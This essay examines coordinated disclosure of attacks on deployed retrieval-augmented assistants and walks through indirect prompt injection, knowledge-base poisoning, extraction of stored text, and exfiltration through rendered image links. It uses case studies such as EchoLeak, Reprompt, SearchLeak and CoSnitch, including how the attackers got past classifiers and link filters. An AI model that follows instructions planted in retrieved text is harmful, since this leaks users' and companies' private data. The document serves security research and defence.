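# Responsible disclosure and the publication of attacks on deployed RAG systems

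## RAG products, the attacks on them and the rules of disclosure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents and gives what it finds to a language model as context for the answer. Companies use RAG with their email, files and help pages because a language model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and doesn't include the company's private documents. RAG also lets text written by strangers reach the model, and since 2023 researchers have shown several ways to make RAG products leak private data or repeat an answer that an attacker planted. Responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, is a set of customs for how researchers handle such findings.

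Suppose a researcher has a working attack on an office assistant that companies use today. The researcher can tell only the vendor and let it decide whether anyone else learns of the flaw, tell the vendor now and publish after a fix or an agreed date, or publish immediately. If only the vendor knows, customers go on trusting the product and the vendor has little reason to hurry. If the researcher waits to publish, an attacker who has found the same flaw can use it in the meantime. Publishing immediately gives the method to people who might never have worked it out. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of this kind since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and whom else to tell, which the finder keeps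 asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

For a RAG product the answers depend a good deal on which part of the system failed, so the parts come first.

### The path of a query

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides a RAG system into a knowledge database, a retriever that searches it, and a language model. A deployed RAG product, meaning one that customers use, has another important part, the screen that displays the answer. For example, an assistant might be able to read an employee's mailbox and the company's shared files. An employee in purchasing asks it what delivery date a supplier promised.

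The system does most of its work during indexing, before the employee asks a question. It cuts emails and files into passages, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the vector alongside the original text. The store is therefore a second copy of the company's private papers. *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a survey, found no mention of protecting those stored passages in the work it covered. Outsiders can also get text into the store without breaking in, because anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email. In other products, according to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), they can use a public web page if the product indexes the web, or a product review or support ticket if those feed the store.

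Retrieval starts when the employee presses enter. The system turns the question into a vector too, measures how close it is to each stored vector, and passes on the *k* closest passages, where *k* is a number the developer sets. In this basic scheme the score depends only on the two vectors, so a stranger's email about delivery dates can rank as high as the purchasing manager's. An assistant limited to the employee's access rights won't retrieve a colleague's salary letter, but it can still retrieve a hostile email from the employee's own inbox.

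The system then combines the developer's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into one continuous prompt. Many of the attacks described below exploit the fact that a language model has no reliable way to separate the instructions in that prompt from the material it is supposed to work on. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) add that developers cannot clean free-form language as strictly as they clean structured database input, because it has no fixed format to check against.

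The model then writes the answer, which can leak data by repeating a private passage to someone who should not see it. In some products, called "agentic", the model can also start further searches or use tools, such as one that sends mail. *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that each extra round of retrieval is another chance to pick up planted text, and that an injected instruction can then leak information through a later action.

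The last step is rendering, in which the employee's mail program or browser turns the answer into formatted text with links and pictures. To show a picture, the program must request it from a server, and the address in that request can carry data. Rendering an answer can therefore send data out before the employee clicks on anything, which is how EchoLeak worked. Data exfiltration is the security term for moving private data out of a system to a place the attacker can read.

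An attack on a RAG assistant may need to get malicious text indexed, have the model follow the instructions in it, and send data out through the answer, a tool or the screen. A vendor can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. For example, Microsoft could stop the screen from fetching certain images. This specific fix would stop one demonstrated attack but leave the underlying weakness, which is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

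### Injection, poisoning and extraction

In indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved content as if the user or developer had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first described the attack and demonstrated it on real products. Until then, people had mostly thought of prompt injection as something a user did by typing into a chatbot. The paper considered cases where the user is innocent and the text comes from somewhere else.

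They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the code assistant GitHub Copilot, along with mock applications they built with simulated email, search and memory. They tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in the Edge browser that let it read the open page, and they loaded the pages from their own machine so that no other user could encounter the planted text. Text invisible to a reader of the page could steer the assistant. It tried to get a user to give their name and follow a link that would have passed the name on. It also gave false summaries of search results and, when instructed, avoided a specified newspaper. In the mock email application, the model forwarded the planted instructions to the user's contacts. Bing Chat's filters missed instructions in a page that they would normally have caught in the chat window.

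Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, and their injections into GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, and could only reason about it. But they report that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, so turning the idea into a working attack took little skill.

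Later surveys have kept the definition. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also defines the attack by its route, through the retrieval pipeline rather than the user's question. *A Layered Security Framework* explains that, as a result, a defence that inspects only what the user typed will miss the attack, and a single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

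Knowledge-base poisoning means planting documents in the store so that chosen questions retrieve them and get the attacker's answer. A planted document can simply state something false, without any instructions, and the model is working as its developer intended when it repeats the claim. (Usage varies: *A Layered Security Framework* uses "poisoning" for planted documents that carry hidden instructions, which is injection by the definition above.) According to Zou and colleagues, the attack works only if the search returns the planted text for the chosen question and the model gives the chosen answer after reading it. In their laboratory tests, planting five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions in one standard set, although the attacker could neither read the store nor query the retriever or the model.

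That figure assumes the attacker can get five texts into the store, which is easier for a product that searches the open web than for one that searches only contracts. It also comes from models from 2023 and 2024. There is some evidence from a product in use. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), the security firm Zenity showed that one crafted document could make a production version of Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently state falsehoods. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted text persists across queries and sessions, so it may remain in the store after the vendor repairs the software.

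When private stored text is extracted from a RAG system, the attacker is the person asking the questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the attack as crafting queries to get protected information out. *The Good and The Bad* (2024), an early study of it, found RAG systems highly susceptible. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a real product, OpenAI's customised GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a builder can load with files and offer to others. They picked 25 at random and got stored text out of every one with no more than two queries each. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of the text word for word from a GPT that held a 77,000-word book, and 3% from one that held about 1.6 million words.

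Laboratory work by Qi and colleagues suggests why this is hard to train away. They scored how closely a model's output matched the passages it had retrieved, on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest Llama 2 chat model scored about 80 and the largest about 90. Training models to follow instructions, which makes them useful as assistants, raised the score by about 66 points on average. These models are old, and the team also found defences that helped a great deal.

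These attacks harm different people, which affects whom a researcher should tell. An injected email harms the person using the assistant, while extraction harms whoever supplied the files. With a customised GPT, that is the person who built it, not the user or the vendor, and the builder may not know that strangers can read the files.

### The terms of disclosure

A researcher who reports a flaw usually sends a proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit it. For older software, this might be a program that took weeks to write. For a RAG product, it may be a document with a few sentences in it, so anyone who sees the proof has most of what they need to repeat the attack.

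Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. During this wait, called the embargo, those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. Researchers can contact the vendor directly or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify a report, decide whether to take the case, try to contact the vendor, and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt. If a vendor stops answering, some researchers give notice and publish on their own. Under full disclosure, researchers publish a flaw's details as early as possible, without waiting for the vendor.

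An embargo protects customers only until someone else, possibly an attacker, independently finds the same flaw. This is called rediscovery, and it is the reason embargoes have deadlines. The right deadline depends partly on who installs the fix. A hosted product runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can repair it for everyone in an afternoon. With a self-hosted product, each customer must install the fix, and many will still be exposed when the details are published.

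Publishing a vulnerability normally produces an advisory, which is the vendor's public notice, and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which lets vendors, customers and researchers confirm that they mean the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-24299 identifies a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that the researcher Johann Rehberger described in a May 2026 piece cited in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). The identifier does not establish a flaw's severity, which organizations can score differently. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

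A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Safe harbours matter more for hosted products, because outsiders can test the live product only through an account on the vendor's service.

Greshake and colleagues' conduct shows how awkwardly this vocabulary fits. They told OpenAI and Microsoft, then published the prompts, screenshots of the results and the code of the mock applications. They called it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability in the classical sense, since everybody already knew that prompts could steer these models. They also thought a clear-cut defence would be difficult to achieve at the least, and argued that publication would get more people working on one and let users know the risk. This argument has some merit, because an embargo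 that lasts until a fix could continue indefinitely if nobody expects one. But the argument concerns the underlying weakness, and it does not fully explain why the appendix had to include working prompts for one particular product.

### How the rules came about

In the nineteenth century, locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In computing, the argument goes back to CERT/CC, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up in November 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the early internet. Some people in the field thought CERT/CC served them badly, and in November 1993 Scott Chasin founded the mailing list Bugtraq, whose policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of the period, describes open publication as one way that hackers in the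 1990s made themselves into trusted, employable experts.

The case for disclosing flaws before a patch exists was already complete by the end of the 1990s. An article published by USENIX (1999), a computing research association, gives the advocate's reasoning that someone else has probably found, or will find, any flaw that one person finds, so it is better to know about an unpatched problem than to be exposed without knowing.

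Vendors complained that they never got a chance to respond, and the first disclosure deadlines answered that complaint as much as they threatened vendors. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a hacker who went by "rain forest puppy" posted a policy to Bugtraq in 2000 that gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. They had to stay in touch after that, but they didn't have to fix the flaw within the five days. In October of that year, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation or an unusually serious threat. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, so disclosing a flaw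 and releasing a working attack were already separate decisions.

A year later, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing details of vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and said that researchers were arming attackers. Schneier (2001) replied in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict the flow of information. The next summer, Len Rose started a list named Full Disclosure for people who thought that Bugtraq had changed for the worse.

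Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, made the best-known defence of full disclosure in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He wrote that secrecy helps only if attackers cannot find flaws for themselves and vendors repair secret flaws, and he thought both assumptions false. He argued that vendors treat flaws as a public relations problem because a flaw costs customers far more than it costs the vendor, so customers who want repairs have to make the public relations worse. By his account, vendors ignored private reports, then dismissed vague public ones as "theoretical", and began to fix flaws only when researchers published complete details. He accepted coordinated disclosure as a good idea, provided that the threat of full disclosure remains.

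Schneier's opponents were also thinking of the customer. A notice on Bugtraq that January, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007), presented his essay alongside the view of Marcus Ranum, another security expert, that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had mainly created a grey market in exploits. On the Securosis blog, Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, objected that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves. They must wait for the vendor whether or not a flaw is published, but publication tells attackers how to exploit it in the meantime. Schneier's essay addresses the vendor's incentives, but its only real reply to this objection is his judgement that the benefits outweigh the harm most of the time.

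In practice, most of the industry settled on deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard, while CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45. A deadline keeps Schneier's threat and gives the vendor time, but it expires whether or not users have a fix, which leaves Rich's worry unresolved. These rules developed around software with version numbers, where customers could check whether their copy was fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, points out that most consumer models run as closed services. Users cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the vendor changes something.

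## What a vendor's fix closes and what it leaves open

A vendor can usually close the route that a researcher used to attack a RAG product, but the underlying weakness in the model remains, so someone else may find another route to the same data. Disclosure deadlines therefore suit RAG products only partly, because they are based on the assumption that a flaw has a fix and that customers are safe once they have it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful case because it combined this weakness with several ordinary bugs in web software.

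### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant sold to organisations, answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chat history. Aim Security found that an outsider could take data from it by sending an employee one email. In Aim's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment. The email had no effect, however, until Copilot retrieved it in response to a question from the employee.

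Retrieval was the first step in the attack. Copilot searched outside email together with internal documents, so a stranger's message could end up in the same prompt as a confidential file. Copilot would retrieve a message about one subject only for questions on that subject, so Aim wrote a long message that touched on many subjects employees ask about.

Microsoft had placed a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, in front of the model. Aim's email read like a request to the employee, and the classifier let it through. The model followed the instructions in the email. Ravia explains that good training data for such classifiers is scarce, and that an injection can be about almost any topic and in almost any tone or language.

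Next, the model selected sensitive material from the rest of the prompt and wrote it into an image address in its answer. No access control failed in the usual sense, because Copilot had permission to read whatever the employee could read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

Rendering the answer sent the data out. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. A filter removed outside links and images from answers, but it didn't recognise every format for writing them. The browser also loaded images only from permitted addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside page on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

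Microsoft could fix this last step of the attack as it would any web bug. Its engineers could add the missing formats to the filter, stop the Teams service from fetching outside addresses, and test whether a request still got out. Aim's research suggests why one repair might not be enough. Its first working version needed the employee to click a link, a later one needed them to accept an invitation to an attacker's website, and the final version needed neither. A vendor that had heard only about the first version could have fixed it and left the other two working.

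Microsoft could also close the retrieval link. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But this restriction would make Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks what delivery date a supplier promised needs the supplier's email. Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could apply such a restriction themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim writes on its FAQ page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Microsoft may have added this option when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches included a similar one.

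The model can still follow the instructions in the email. Microsoft could retrain its classifier to catch Aim's message and others like it, but nobody can list every way to phrase an instruction. Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences with the steps of the attack. Judging from the design, without running experiments, they expected strict control of outgoing requests to stop the automatic leak, but did not expect labels that mark outside text as untrusted to stop it on their own.

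### From report to publication

Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot before they found the flaw in January 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center that month. Microsoft reserved a CVE identifier on 9 April, according to the flaw's public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security problems in May. By Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May. Aim had agreed to hold its research until the repair was complete, and the advisory and the research both came out on 11 June.

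Gruss called five months very long for a repair of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the problem's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. A 90-day deadline starting in January would have expired by May 1, and CERT/CC's 45-day deadline by mid-March, both before Microsoft had finished the repair. Publishing on either schedule would have revealed a working attack on a product whose customers could do little about it.

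Waiting also left customers using Copilot for months without knowing of the risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. But Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the records that would reveal an attack. Aim's email included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it, and Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen something like a broken image. Customers therefore had to take Microsoft's assurance largely on trust.

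### Later flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT

Varonis, another security firm, published three more Copilot flaws in 2026. Two were in Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, and one was in the enterprise product. The table lists them in the order they were fixed.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | How instructions got in | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot (enterprise) | January 2025 | May 2025 | An outsider's email | An image request that Teams passed on |
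| Reprompt | Copilot Personal (consumer) | August 2025 | January 2026 | A link containing a prompt | Copilot's own web requests |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Not given | By 4 June 2026 | A link containing a prompt | An image request that Bing passed on |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal (consumer) | December 2025 | August 2026 | A link containing a prompt, or a web page | Copilot's own web requests |

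Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack in which a user clicked on a genuine Microsoft link containing the attacker's prompt, and Copilot ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. Varonis credits the security firms Tenable and LayerX with earlier research on the same link feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Varonis added a way past Copilot's protection against leaks, which covered only the first web request. The attacker's server could then reply to each request with further instructions, and choose what to ask for next based on what it had already received. From that point on, the attack was indirect prompt injection. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

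SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) got into the enterprise product the same way. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the researchers say they were surprised that it worked there, given the extra safeguards enterprise products are supposed to have. Data left much as it had in EchoLeak. Bing was on the list of sites from which the browser could load images, and a Bing service would fetch an outside address on request. SearchLeak also exploited a new timing flaw. Microsoft's software made the answer harmless only after the model had finished writing it, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the image request left before the safeguard took effect. One click could expose an employee's email, calendar and files.

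CoSnitch again targeted the consumer product. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the attack, like Reprompt, used a link containing a prompt and sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages. Its new elements were an undocumented setting that made the prompt run automatically and a second way in, through a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise. Text hidden in the page could write an instruction into Copilot's memory, which carries over into later conversations.

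Varonis researchers learned of the setting by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. They based each new question on the last refusal until an answer named the setting. Anyone with an account could have tried this during the eight months between the report and the fix, so the embargo was weaker protection than it might appear.

Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that CoSnitch did not affect enterprise customers. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) accepts this but points out that people forward work email to personal inboxes and keep work documents in personal storage. A flaw in a consumer assistant can therefore expose a company's data even if the company never bought the assistant and its administrators cannot control it.

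None of the accounts of EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch describes a hole that Microsoft closed and someone reopened. Reprompt was in a different product from EchoLeak, and SearchLeak was in a different product from Reprompt. CoSnitch became public later, but Varonis reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft had released the Reprompt fix. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, written in June about EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak, goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that each got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish.

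The disclosures show that the same entry method worked in both the consumer and enterprise products. They also show that a year after EchoLeak, Microsoft was repairing another case in which a service on its permitted list could pass data to a stranger. Microsoft seems to have fixed the instances that researchers reported without finding all the similar ones. The number of disclosures is weaker evidence, because Varonis examined Copilot repeatedly and a team that keeps looking tends to find more.

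OpenAI's ChatGPT provides a better example of an attack adapted to a fix. In September 2025, the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack that used a planted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a connected mailbox. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the victim's browser nor the company network could block it. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from building new web addresses out of private data.

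ZombieAgent, which The Hacker News calls a variant of ShadowLeak, got around this restriction by giving ChatGPT ready-made addresses that leaked the data a little at a time. The attack used apps that users connect to ChatGPT, such as Gmail. The attacker could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory or spread the attack through the victim's mailbox. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 but doesn't say how, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI stopped the general method or only Radware's version of it.

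### The specific fix and the underlying weakness

Vendors keep repairing individual routes partly because language models can't separate commands from other text as reliably as databases can. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a badly written website passes them to its database as commands. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as text. The Hacker News gives the lack of a similar separation in language models as the root cause of Reprompt as well.

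The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same comparison in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It warned that developers can fully mitigate SQL injection but may never be able to do the same for prompt injection. It advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. OpenAI wrote that month that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In November, Anthropic had reported cutting the success rate of attacks on its browser assistant to about 1% in its own tests, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. AI companies have commercial reasons to play the problem down, so their agreement with the NCSC is some evidence that it is right, although this view also excuses them from promising a complete fix.

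Gruss was somewhat more hopeful. He told Goldman that a lasting fix would require redesigning either models, to better distinguish instructions from data, or applications, to impose controls on every model they use. Ravia offers a precedent from older software. Some programming languages let programs overwrite parts of their own memory, and engineers developed a strong defence against one form of this bug after naming that form and studying it separately. On this view, engineers could make prompt injection much less dangerous without eliminating it. The precedent is fair, although Aim was selling protections of this kind and so had an interest in the conclusion.

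In the meantime, vendors can limit what an injected instruction achieves. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that takes its title from Aim's report, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A vendor that reliably removes any one of these prevents data theft, even if the model still follows hostile instructions. The model can still give a false answer, because that does not require sending data out.

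Some flaws in AI products have little to do with this weakness. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents four attacks published in July 2026 as signs of a single flaw. The first targets Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that starts certain tasks when the user clicks. Researchers found that another extension could fake the click because Claude for Chrome did not check that it was real. Anthropic could add that check without changing the model, and that could fix the problem completely.

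Researchers who agree to wait for a fix therefore need to decide which fix they mean. Aim waited five months for Microsoft to close the chain it had reported. If it had waited for a model that reliably ignores instructions in email, it still couldn't have published. But publishing after a specific fix also carries risk, because the same approach may still work on a product with a similar design whose vendor has fixed nothing.

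### Hosted and self-hosted products

EchoLeak's CVE record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so every customer got the fix without installing anything. For SearchLeak, Microsoft told customers on 4 June, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the notice for transparency. Varonis published its account eleven days later, when no customers were still waiting to install a fix.

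Attackers also have no patch to study when the product is hosted. When a vendor distributes a new version of a program, anyone can compare it with the old one and work out what the flaw was, even if the researcher publishes nothing. With a hosted product, the code stays on the vendor's servers. An attacker might notice that the product behaves differently, but this reveals much less about the flaw than two copies of the software would.

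Customers of self-hosted products are in a worse position because they have to install the fix themselves. Suppose a law firm runs an open-source RAG tool on its own machines. Someone at the firm has to see the advisory, check that the new version works with the firm's documents, and install it. Another firm may have nobody assigned to do this. Attackers can learn from the released fix where to look while both firms are still exposed, and they have attacked self-hosted tools this way. A researcher can reasonably publish details of a hosted flaw soon after the vendor repairs it, but customers of a self-hosted product need time after the fix is released to install it.

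In practice, a company may keep its own document store and build its own chat screen but rent the model from a hosted service. The model's vendor can update the model for all its customers, but only the company can repair a chat screen that loads images from any source. A researcher who finds an attack on such a product may have to report it to both, and one may finish its fix months before the other.

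Even for a fully hosted product, a vendor's fix protects only its own customers. Gruss worried that attacks like EchoLeak could work on other companies' assistants, and he hoped that publication would make their vendors "wake up". Any vendor that first heard of EchoLeak on 11 June had no time to fix its own product before the attack became public, so for its customers, Aim's coordinated disclosure had much the same effect as full disclosure. Telling every vendor with a similar design in advance would have helped them, but it would also have given many more people the chance to leak the details.

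Text planted in an assistant's memory, like text planted in a document store, can remain after the vendor's fix. Varonis says an instruction written into Copilot's memory through CoSnitch stays there until the user deletes it, and changing a password does not remove it. Unless Microsoft searched for such instructions, one planted before August 2026 could still influence Copilot's answers after the fix.

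### Confirming that a fix works

With conventional software, a researcher can often check a fix by installing the repaired version and running the proof of concept again. This is harder with a RAG product because the language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and most products choose among the likely ones partly by chance. The same question with the same documents can therefore produce a leak on one try and a harmless answer on the next.

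If an attack works 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it 20 times after a supposed fix has about a 36% chance of seeing only failures, even when the vendor has changed nothing. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each try fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get this probability below 5%, the researcher needs 59 tries for an attack that works 5% of the time and 299 for one that works 1% of the time, a rate that may still be enough for an attacker who emails a thousand employees.

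This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the product does not change between them. But vendors of hosted products can replace the model, adjust a filter or rewrite the standing instructions without telling anyone. If an attack that worked on Monday fails on Thursday, the vendor may have repaired the flaw, or it may have installed a model that responds differently to that wording, in which case the next update could bring the attack back. A version number would help to tell these cases apart, but the version field in EchoLeak's CVE record contains only a dash.

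In January 2026, Varonis reported that a Copilot link containing a prompt ran the prompt immediately. In August, it reported that such a link only filled in the text box, and that the user had to press Enter unless the link also used the undocumented setting. Microsoft may have changed this when it fixed Reprompt, or at some other time. Neither report explains the difference, and outsiders can no longer test the January product.

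Advisories don't add much. Microsoft gave the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, to its notices for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and a third flaw, CVE-2026-26129. Customers learn from them that someone could have obtained information and that no action is necessary. SearchLeak's notice doesn't mention the link, the timing fault or Bing, so a customer who wanted to know what Microsoft had changed would have to read Varonis' report.

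The bugs in the web software are easier to check than the model. A tester can bypass the model by putting a forbidden image address straight into an answer and watching whether the browser requests it. But this requires internal access to the product, which the vendor has and the researcher usually doesn't. Even access doesn't guarantee that the vendor will find every problem right away, since Microsoft had it in April 2025 and was still finding problems with EchoLeak in May. An outside researcher can repeat the original attack many times, record the date of each attempt and ask the vendor which component it changed. If the vendor won't answer, the researcher can report that the attack has stopped working but can't say why with any confidence.

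## What happens to a report

Before a vendor can fix a reported flaw, the researcher has to find an address that accepts reports, and someone at the vendor has to read the report and agree that it describes a flaw. The vendor's staff also decide whether the flaw is of a kind they deal with, how serious it is, and whether to tell anyone once they have fixed it. A report about a RAG product can fail at any of these points, often because the staff see an assistant reading text and responding to it, as they built it to do.

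### Finding a channel

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and about 16% accepted reports but didn't pay for them. The remaining 21 (8%) gave a contact address and little else.

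Companies that supply models did much better than the rest. Only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. The sample excludes companies that merely put an AI chatbot on their website, so the figures may not apply to a retailer with an assistant that searches its help pages. Piao and colleagues took a preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI parts, and suspect that these vendors have not yet written policies for AI flaws.

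When a RAG product has several suppliers, a researcher may not know which model it uses or who runs it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or say whose model it is.

*FLARE-AI*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, the US agency CISA and public databases of AI incidents. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53. Three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports said they need to know this to decide what to handle first.

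Most of the forms ask for the model's name and leave other details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. These details matter for RAG products because a model that leaks data through one chat screen may be unable to leak it through another.

The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers did not know about the existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Anyone who found a flaw in several companies' products had to fill in a different form for each, and there was little sign that developers passed reports to their competitors.

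The paper draws on the survey and the consultation to identify five problems with reporting channels. They are hard to find, their scope is unclear, they collect inconsistent information, they seldom share it, and they give little guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

In the proposed system, the reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs reports of such material to the proper authorities and uses the other answers to choose the next questions. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter gets a single machine-readable report, which they can download and send themselves or have the system send to the developers, coordinators and databases they select. By default the system keeps no copy, to avoid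 creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

This would make it easier to tell vendors with similar assistants about a flaw like EchoLeak before publication, although a reporter would have to leave out any database that publishes what it receives. The researchers improved the form after watching people use prototypes, but they have not measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system also chooses some recipients based on the model the reporter names, which doesn't help much if the fault is in a chat screen another company built. The paper leaves flaws that pass between suppliers to future work.

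### In scope or out of scope

A vendor usually lists in its policy the flaws it will consider, called "in scope", and those it won't. Piao and colleagues found that 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The study's acceptance rates all come from those 48, and each rate covers only the policies that mention that attack. Prompt injection came up 14 times and vendors accepted it 10 times, or 71%. Jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules, came up 11 times and vendors accepted it 3 times, or 27%. Of all 264 vendors, then, at most 10, or about 4%, said in writing that they accept reports of prompt injection.

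The table shows how often policies accepted several kinds of flaw in the count by Piao and colleagues.

| How the policy describes the flaw | Times accepted | Times mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Getting past authorisation | 8 | 8 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 7 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 |

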